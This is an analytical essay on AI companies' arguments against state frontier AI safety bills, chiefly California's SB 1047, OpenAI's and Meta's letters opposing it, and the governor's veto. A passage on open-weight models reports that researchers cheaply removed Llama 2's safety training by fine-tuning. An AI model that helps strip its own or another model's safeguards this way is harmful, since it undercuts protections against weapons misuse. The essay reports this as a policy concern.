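# National-security and patchwork arguments in AI companies' opposition to state AI safety bills

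## State AI safety bills and three arguments for leaving them to Washington

Since 2024, several American states have considered bills to address the most serious dangers of artificial intelligence, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The bills apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable and expensive general-purpose models. Many of those companies have opposed the bills, arguing that national security is a federal responsibility, that each state will write different rules, and that such rules hold back American companies but not Chinese ones. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) made the dispute public. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

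### How federal law displaces state law

States can regulate a new technology without permission from Congress. They have a general power, called the police power, to make laws for public health, safety and welfare. But the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law, so federal law can displace state laws, which is called preemption.

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes several forms of preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts can also infer that Congress meant to preempt when federal regulation of a field leaves no room for the states, or when the federal interest in the field is dominant. Nuclear safety is one such field. Courts can draw the same inference when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when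 the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. However, courts have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, though they have applied this presumption unevenly.

Each of these forms of preemption requires a federal law that displaces state law, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. A president cannot preempt state laws alone. Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but it preempted none of them, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The order told the Justice Department to look for state laws to challenge in court and told agencies to look for grants to withhold. Courts can still strike down state laws under the "dormant" commerce clause when Congress has not legislated, but under a 2023 Supreme Court decision a state law generally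 breaches that clause only by deliberately favouring in-state businesses over outsiders. Bullock expects the state frontier safety laws to survive a challenge on that ground. A company that wants states to leave frontier AI to Washington therefore has little basis for arguing in court that a state law is void, and mostly has to persuade legislators and governors that leaving the issue to Washington is good policy.

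Congress has faced the same choice with earlier technologies. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at a century of cases and found three main purposes behind preemption: to stop conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep one outlier state from setting policy for everyone, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. Congress has usually replaced the state laws it removed with a federal rule. It may have to, since the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field without also regulating the private companies in it.

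Car emissions rules show how the politics of state regulation tend to develop. California set the first limits in the early 1960s. Carmakers fought them, then argued that California was a special case that other states did not need to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the same companies asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode the states' emissions rules but let California alone apply for a waiver, and the industry found that it could manage with two standards.

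A federal rule can be a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops states from going further.

### Why states moved first

After Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, criticised SB 1047, Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote the bill, sent her a letter explaining why he had not waited for Congress. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) argued that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had instead passed its own laws on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. The largest AI developers had promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and SB 1047 would have required them to do so.

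President Biden's executive order on AI, the one substantial federal measure, looked as if it might not last. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (August 2024) noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and that Wiener gave this as a further reason for California to legislate.

MultiState, a government-relations firm, counted fewer than 200 AI bills across the state legislatures in 2023 and 635 in 2024, of which 99 passed (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*). Engine, which lobbies for startups, put the figure for the 2026 sessions above 1,500 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Very few of these bills concern frontier developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the laws passed in 2024 dealt with particular uses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes (22 states) and political advertising (17 states).

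A House proposal since then, from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November 2026 three other House members outlined a frontier safety bill that one of them said would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, but they had not yet released its text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December 2026.

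### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered very few companies. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that trained an existing covered model further also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. As Wiener pointed out to Lofgren, the duties applied to developers doing business in California, so a company could not escape them by moving its offices.

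What the developer had to guard against was "critical harm", meaning any of these:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
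- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count.

The duties began before training, when a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the kind of document that later laws and most companies call a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state Attorney General the full one on request.

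Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance each year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces).

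Critics called the shutdown duty a "kill switch". It covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so a developer did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The bill also did not require developers to get a licence. Wiener contrasted this with the approach that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023, under which a company would need government approval in advance.

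Enforcement fell to the Attorney General, who could sue for any violation and seek an injunction, damages or both. Civil penalties applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The imminent-risk clause and the injunctions allowed pre-harm enforcement, meaning the state could penalise or restrain a developer before anyone had been hurt. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers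 of similarly powerful models.

The bill also protected whistleblowers, set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, and planned a public computing cluster. Several provisions deferred to the federal government. Developers' duties did not apply to the extent that federal law preempted them, or where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. State guidance had to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

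Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The state Senate approved it in May by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amendments between 5 June and 22 August. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It reached the governor on 9 September. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people would use them.

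### The three arguments

Opponents tend to combine their arguments, which are easier to judge separately. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill would duplicate federal efforts and that it threatened a "patchwork of regulations". Trump's order of December 2025 combined a complaint about a patchwork with a warning about American "AI dominance".

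According to the federal-jurisdiction argument, only the federal government should regulate frontier AI risk, because weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure threaten the whole nation. Proponents argue that only the federal government has the intelligence, weapons expertise and constitutional responsibility to deal with such threats.

According to the patchwork argument, one national standard should replace the state rules because each differing set of rules adds cost and delay for a developer that offers the same model in every state, while the differences themselves make nobody safer. Engine makes the argument most directly, saying that the trouble for startups is "not any single rule but the lack of consistency across them".

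The China argument is that states should not impose AI safety rules because those rules would help China. Its proponents say that American and Chinese developers are racing for a lead that matters to national security, and that state rules burden the Americans while leaving the Chinese largely untouched. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year, The Markup reported.

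None of the three arguments depends on the others. If one state passed a well-drafted law that was inexpensive to follow, and no other state passed anything, the federal-jurisdiction argument would still apply because a state wrote the law. The patchwork argument would not apply, since a developer who followed that law everywhere would have a single set of duties. The China argument would have little force, because complying would cost next to nothing. If the other forty-nine states then copied the law word for word, the patchwork argument would still not apply, because the laws would be identical, but the federal-jurisdiction argument would apply to all fifty.

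Suppose Congress enacted a national law as demanding as SB 1047 and overrode the state versions. This is plausible, since Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft in September 2026 that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Such a law would meet every demand made in the first two arguments. The China argument would apply to it as much as to an equally demanding state law, because an American developer loses the same time and money whichever government imposes the rule.

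Two of the arguments also match historical purposes of preemption that Fu and Phillips-Robins identified, namely uniformity and federal expertise. The China argument does not clearly match any purpose on their list. It is an argument for lighter rules, and it supports federal over state regulation only if the federal rules would be lighter.

### What the companies stand to lose or gain

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earns its money from subscriptions and paid access to its models. State rules would make it pay for audits and legal work and might delay its releases, and California's SB 1047 would also have let the state sue it. If a federal standard replaced state law, OpenAI would have only one government to satisfy and lobby.

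Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and in 2024 it was giving away its Llama models. People had downloaded them more than 300 million times by that August, The Markup reported. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify their trained parameters. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over the risks from modified copies as well as from the model itself. This would have burdened an open-weight company more than OpenAI, because nobody can recall a model once it is on other people's machines.

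Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and presents itself as the developer that takes safety most seriously. A law making every frontier developer publish a safety framework would require little new work from Anthropic, which already writes one, and would hold its competitors to the same practice. The advantage over its main rivals may be small, since Bullock notes that every frontier developer already creates and publishes such protocols. Duties beyond its existing practice would require money and time from Anthropic, as they would from other developers. Its reputation for safety also gives it a commercial reason to be seen supporting regulation, whatever details it prefers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that a federal bill the company had been circulating among lawmakers put its business interests ahead of its stated concern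 for safety.

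## OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 and who should govern national-security risks

OpenAI (2024) made the federal-jurisdiction argument most fully in a letter of 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted on SB 1047. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, sent it to Wiener and copied Newsom and the members of the Assembly. Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially the aim of ensuring that companies develop and release frontier models safely, but he objected to California pursuing that aim. He argued that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" because AI matters so much to national security and American competitiveness.

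### Kwon's claims

Kwon began with CBRN weapons. SB 1047 required developers to guard against them in their safety protocols, and it put the state Attorney General and a new Board of Frontier Models in charge of oversight. Kwon thought this role should go instead to federal bodies such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department (including the US AI Safety Institute), the National Security Council, and the defence and intelligence agencies. He wrote that they have the knowledge and resources to manage a crisis and can deal with other governments if it crosses a border.

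He also argued that few people understand both weapons and frontier models, and that if states compete with federal agencies to hire them, every agency will have too little expertise and national policy will be weaker and more fragmented.

Kwon also argued that the federal government should make decisions about open-weight models, because those decisions are tied to export controls and investment rules. He said that a federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China, and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

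SB 1047 contained no export controls, which are a federal matter. It did affect open release, since it barred developers from publishing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Kwon could have argued this point more strongly. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. A state law that discouraged their release would have worked against that nonbinding advice.

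Kwon's last argument was that the telephone and the internet are "primarily regulated by the federal government" and that AI should be too. States have regulated both, however. The Communications Act of 1934 created a federal regulator for interstate calls but left calls within a state to that state's own commission. In 2018 California passed its own net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block it. Wiener also wrote that law, and Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, appeared beside him to support it (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018).

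Kwon accepted that states could legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and could help to build data centres and power plants. OpenAI was ready to work with them on such laws. But most state AI laws were already of that kind, so his proposal would have left in place most of the "patchwork of state laws" he had complained about.

### What he took from members of Congress

Kwon relied on Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and quoted her twice. Both quotations concern the economy: innovation drives California's prosperity, and companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. They come from her 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Her main objection in that letter was that no standard tests would let a developer establish with confidence that a model could cause critical harm, so the bill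 would attach liability to guidance that did not exist. She also thought it neglected proven harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favour of hypothetical ones. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, and nowhere claimed that the subject was off limits to a state.

Lofgren and OpenAI opposed the bill for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Lofgren saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, while OpenAI's Kwon took the danger seriously enough to want the National Security Council involved.

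On 15 August eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, asked Newsom in a letter to veto the bill if it passed. They repeated much of her earlier letter. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that developers could not fairly be expected to control everything users do with open models. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Kwon credited this letter to Pelosi and the delegation together, but Pelosi had not signed it. A day later she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in her own statement, published by her office as *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California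 Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

A better statement of Kwon's case was already in circulation, and he did not cite it. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly. (Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley, had also signed the letter to Newsom.) The two had often defended California's laws against preemption, including its privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution. On this subject, they wrote, the federal interest was strong enough that the state should defer. They gave three reasons:

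- The best defence against CBRN weapons is federal control of the physical tools needed to make them.
- California cannot stop someone from publishing an open model in another state, from which Californians can download it.
- Only the federal government can negotiate AI rules with other countries.

Controls on laboratory equipment and materials would help against CBRN weapons whatever the rules for models, but not against cyberattacks on a power grid, which SB 1047 also covered. The point about downloads doesn't hold for most of the companies concerned, because the bill applied to any frontier developer doing business in California, wherever it published its models. It does hold for a foreign developer with no business in the state, but Congress would have trouble regulating that developer too. The third reason is sound, but it supports letting Congress override state law when it makes an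 agreement, and Congress already has that power.

### The replies

Wiener answered Kwon the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), writing that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the board, he objected to who would oversee developers and did not criticize their duties. Wiener took this as an admission that the duties were reasonable.

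He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but it had not, and he doubted that it would. He wrote that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning on data privacy, it would still be waiting for Congress, and Californians would have no protection for their data.

Wiener answered the national-security argument with two endorsements. One came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He called the bill a "balanced legislative proposal" that picked up where Biden's executive order left off. The other came from Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Neither man spoke for the government, but Kwon's argument was largely about who has the expertise, and Weber had worked on the weapons in question for years and did not conclude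 that a state should stay out.

Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument", which the industry had also made against the privacy law. Moving would not exempt them from the bill, which answers half of Lofgren's warning. A company could still withhold a model from California, though this would be expensive. Lofgren had a real example of a company withholding models, since Meta had recently kept its most advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the European Union. Wiener had already replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that escaping the bill this way meant doing no business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

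He also disputed Lofgren's account of the science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI Safety Institute, had published a detailed draft on misuse risks in July. If legislators waited until standards were completely clear, he wrote, they would never pass anything. In response to the charge that the dangers were hypothetical, he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their own models. Lofgren had also overstated one duty, writing that firms would have to "adhere" to federal guidance when the bill only required them to "consider" it.

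William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on policy, joined the debate on 22 August. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) called the existing federal efforts "woefully inadequate" because they neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. The letter argued that if Congress did act, it could preempt the California law, and quoted Anthropic's doubt that Congress would act in time. It also noted that OpenAI had warned it might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act but had then stayed.

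Their distrust came from experience with OpenAI. According to their letter, the company had demanded that departing employees give up the right to criticise it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars, and had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred the outlet to Kwon's letter.

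Saunders and Kokotajlo had an obvious quarrel with their former employer, but anyone can check what they wrote about federal law against the three bills that Kwon praised. One would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would have expanded access to computing for research, and the third would have funded AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have required a developer to make a model safe.

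Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, responded in *Setting the Record Straight* that if the members of Congress thought the matter was a federal responsibility, they could pass a law on the same risks and override California's.

### Secret knowledge and reasonable care

The federal government's expertise gives Kwon's argument some support. To find out whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. A state lawyer without a security clearance cannot make that judgment, and neither can most company employees.

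NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of specialists from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others. Under agreements made in May 2026, the Commerce Department's CAISI can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). No state could assemble anything like this, so Kwon was right that the federal government should handle classified threats.

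SB 1047 would have had developers, not California, test their models. If the state sued, a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Courts routinely make such judgments with the help of expert witnesses. A state court does not need intelligence about who might want to steal a dangerous virus to decide that a laboratory stored it carelessly. A developer that had sent its model to federal testers could have cited that as evidence of its care.

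The bill would not have taken many experts away from Washington either. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that earlier drafts had set up a new state division to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications. Wiener agreed to drop the division on 15 August, six days before Kwon wrote. That left a nine-member board, on which the California Legislature reserved one seat each for experts in CBRN weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The state would also have needed people to write its guidance and auditing rules, and the auditors would have needed specialists. Some competition for staff was likely, but Kwon gave no estimate of it, and the companies were also hiring from the same small pool.

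A harder problem, which Kwon did not raise, would arise if the state sued a developer whose most important safety test was classified. Whether the company had taken reasonable care might depend on the results, but it could not lawfully give them to a state official without clearance. It is not clear that the bill's exceptions for federal preemption and federal contracts would have covered a voluntary testing agreement.

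California might also have sued over a model that had satisfied federal testers. A law that leaves these problems open is defective, but a legislature can fix them by specifying how its officials should treat classified evidence and how much weight a federal test carries, so they don't justify excluding states altogether.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

States can regulate a hazard with security implications alongside the federal government, as some do with chemical plants. A chlorine tank near a city can leak, or a terrorist can blow it up. New Jersey passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act in 1985, the year after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The act required plants that handled the most dangerous chemicals to assess and reduce the risk of a release. Congress created a national programme in 1990 and let states go further, which California does.

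After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government also took on protecting chemical plants from terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security's programme checked workers against the terrorist watch list, which no state could have done for itself. When Congress rewrote the programme in 2014, it still let states set stricter security rules unless these actually conflicted with the federal ones. Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, which ended the watch-list checks but left the states' own safety laws in force.

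Under this arrangement, federal officials keep the secret information, and the company has a duty under state law to run its plant carefully. SB 1047 would have produced a similar arrangement.

Nuclear safety would have given Kwon a better precedent than the telephone. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupies the whole field of nuclear safety, except for limited powers Congress has given to the states. California could block new reactors for economic reasons, but not because it feared radiation. A single mistake at a reactor can harm several states, the technology grew out of a weapons programme, and the expertise was federal from the start. These features resemble what OpenAI says about frontier AI.

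But the states lost authority over reactor safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses each reactor before it runs, inspects it, and can order it to shut down. Frontier models had no comparable regulator in August 2024, when the federal government relied mostly on voluntary commitments and on reporting requirements under Biden's executive order.

Companies in the nuclear industry also remained subject to some state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not bar punitive damages under Oklahoma law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated an employee. The nuclear example therefore supports a case for Congress to set up a licensing authority and then displace state safety rules, but it gives much less support to a company asking a state to hold off on regulating while no such authority exists.

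### What Newsom decided

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as OpenAI had hoped, but he rejected its main argument. He said he disagreed with those who claimed that California had no role in regulating the national-security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He did not mention a patchwork of state laws, competition with China or companies leaving the state.

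He objected to the bill's size and cost thresholds because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's text partly supports his objection. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold, but the statute allowed the cost threshold to change only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that a company had trained for $20 million.

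He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions". Basing rules on the setting suits a harm like discrimination, where the danger depends on whether an employer or a bank is using the system, but it suits CBRN weapons badly. Someone looking for help with a pathogen can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use for recipes, so a regulator can learn very little about the risk from the setting.

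Newsom may have had other reasons. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. But he did not treat national security as a matter for the federal government alone. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess generative AI's potential threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier developers on risks to the energy supply. In his signing message, Newsom (2024) told it to examine water systems next and then communications. Kwon wanted federal agencies to do this kind of security work, but California was already doing it with the companies' help.

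Lofgren welcomed the veto. She now said that AI risk "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were "both moving" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that companies trying to build an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Pelosi and the other members of Congress who had opposed the bill, asking them to pass the parts they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

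### What became of the federal bodies

Kwon had cited Biden's executive order as evidence that Washington was already acting. The order used emergency production powers to require developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary commitments that OpenAI and others had made to the White House in July 2023 were separate and unenforceable. The three bills that Kwon had praised all died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

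The AI Safety Institute, on which Newsom had also relied, fared better. It became CAISI in June 2025, and its taskforce on national-security testing kept growing, according to NIST. CAISI signed the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The federal government can now examine frontier models far more thoroughly than it could when Kwon wrote OpenAI's letter.

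CAISI's testing agreements are still voluntary, and the centre still has no basis in statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in 2026, described officials competing for control of AI policy and warned that a hostile administration could easily abolish the centre. A bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law. Until Congress passes such a law, a developer that refuses to let CAISI test a model breaks no federal law on frontier AI.

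## Meta's opposition to state rules, from open models to campaign money

Meta objected to SB 1047 two months before OpenAI did, and for different reasons. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a policy vice president and the company's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. It was Meta's first public criticism of a state's attempt to regulate AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but that the bill got the technology wrong.

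### Sherman's objections

Sherman complained that the bill would make developers meet standards that did not exist. He wrote that companies and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use, so a developer could not know in advance which tests would satisfy the state.

He was right that nobody had agreed on a pass mark, but companies did have tests. A month after his letter, Meta published results for Llama 3.1, its largest model so far, from the kind of testing the bill would have required. Meta had asked pairs of volunteers to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the model's help and some with only the internet, and had found no significant difference between the two groups.

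Sherman also objected that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reported his argument that this liability would discourage developers from releasing models openly and leave only a handful on the market. Small firms would then lose one of their main ways to compete.

Wiener replied the same day that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both statements were true, but Sherman was worried about an indirect effect on startups. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. If Meta kept its next model private for fear of lawsuits, a startup with no duties under the bill would still lose a free model to build on.

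SB 1047 would not have applied to any Llama model then available, so Sherman was defending Meta's freedom to give away future ones. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 computing operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, a little over a third of the bill's threshold. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that summer that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much computing as Llama 3.

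Neither the Washington Examiner nor *Big Tech and the little guy* reported any national-security argument in the letter. Other opponents did warn that China would take the lead, and also that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models (Fortune, 2024). Sherman objected mainly to the liability, and that objection would have applied equally to a federal law with the same duties.

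### Copies that nobody can recall

A company like OpenAI keeps its models on servers it controls, so it can filter what users ask, close the accounts of people who misuse a model, retrain the model to fix a weakness, or withdraw it.

Someone who wants to use Llama can download the parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and run them on their own or rented machines. Meta cannot see what that person asks the model, switch the copy off or make them install a safer version if it later publishes one. Meta's licence forbids some uses, but to enforce it the company has to find out who broke it and take them to court.

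Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo this cheaply. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 removing the safety training from a mid-sized version of Llama 2. Their method gave users access to whatever information the model already contained, but added nothing new about weapons. Someone with specialised data could also teach a model things its developer had deliberately left out.

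The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, opposed SB 1047 in an open letter on the grounds that it would penalise companies for opening up their models, although they have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

The same legal duty is therefore riskier for an open-weight developer. If OpenAI misjudges a danger, it can correct the mistake after the first sign of trouble, while Meta has to judge the danger correctly before it releases the model. Uncertainty about what a court will count as reasonable care adds to the risk. But nobody can undo a release, which is also a good reason to demand more care beforehand.

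The two sides mostly agreed about the technology and disagreed about who should pay when something goes wrong. Although the person who modified and misused the model is the obvious candidate, someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to worry about a fine and couldn't pay for $500 million of damage. The original developer has the money and is the only party certain to have had the chance to test the model before anyone could download it.

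On the other hand, Meta was giving Llama away, so most of the benefit went to other people. If Meta also bore the legal risk, it might hold back models that were worth releasing. Sherman's prediction that liability would discourage open release was plausible, though nobody could say how large the effect would be.

### What the amendments fixed

Wiener dealt with the shutdown problem in June 2024, when he limited the duty to copies that the developer controls.

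In August he added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. A startup that spent $2 million adapting a covered model would not count as a developer and would have no duties under the bill. This addressed the fear that small firms would have to comply just because they had built on someone else's model.

It helped Meta much less. A company fine-tuning a covered model would have taken over the developer's duties only if it also used at least the bill's minimum computing power, which was nearly four-fifths of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model from scratch. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost every modified copy.

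Others shared Meta's concern about open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before he announced the August amendments, saying they supported responsible development but the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Hugging Face makes money from hosting open models, but Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had less at stake commercially than Meta.

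The final bill exempted information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also excused developers from responsibility for harm done by a model combined with other software, if the model had contributed little to the harm.

Suppose someone spent $200 removing a covered model's refusals, and the model then explained how to grow a pathogen, using information that is hard to find elsewhere. Researchers had already shown how cheap such tampering is, so a court could fairly have asked whether the developer had tested the model with its refusals removed. A developer that had not done so would have had trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

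Now suppose a well-funded laboratory spends $5 million training the same model on its own unpublished virology data. Most of the danger would come from data the developer never had. The developer would have a good but not certain defence, because the bill required developers to assess the risks of later modifications without specifying how expensive or unusual a modification they had to anticipate. This was Meta's strongest remaining objection. Wiener could have met it by limiting the duty to modifications that were cheap and foreseeable at the time of release.

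In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which included a bar on release similar to the one in SB 1047. Meta would not release a model that it judged to pose a high risk of enabling a cyber, chemical or biological attack until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing a model if it judged the risk critical. Meta applies this framework itself, while under the bill the Attorney General could have challenged its judgment in court. But once Meta had committed itself to making these judgments, it was harder to argue that the lack of agreed standards made them impossible.

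### Open models and the race with China

Meta also made a national-security argument, but mainly to the federal government. In March 2024, three months before Sherman's letter, Meta (2024) told the Commerce Department agency studying open-weight models that the United States should make its technology "the standard on which developers around the world build". The company argued that this would spread American values and bring economic and security benefits for decades.

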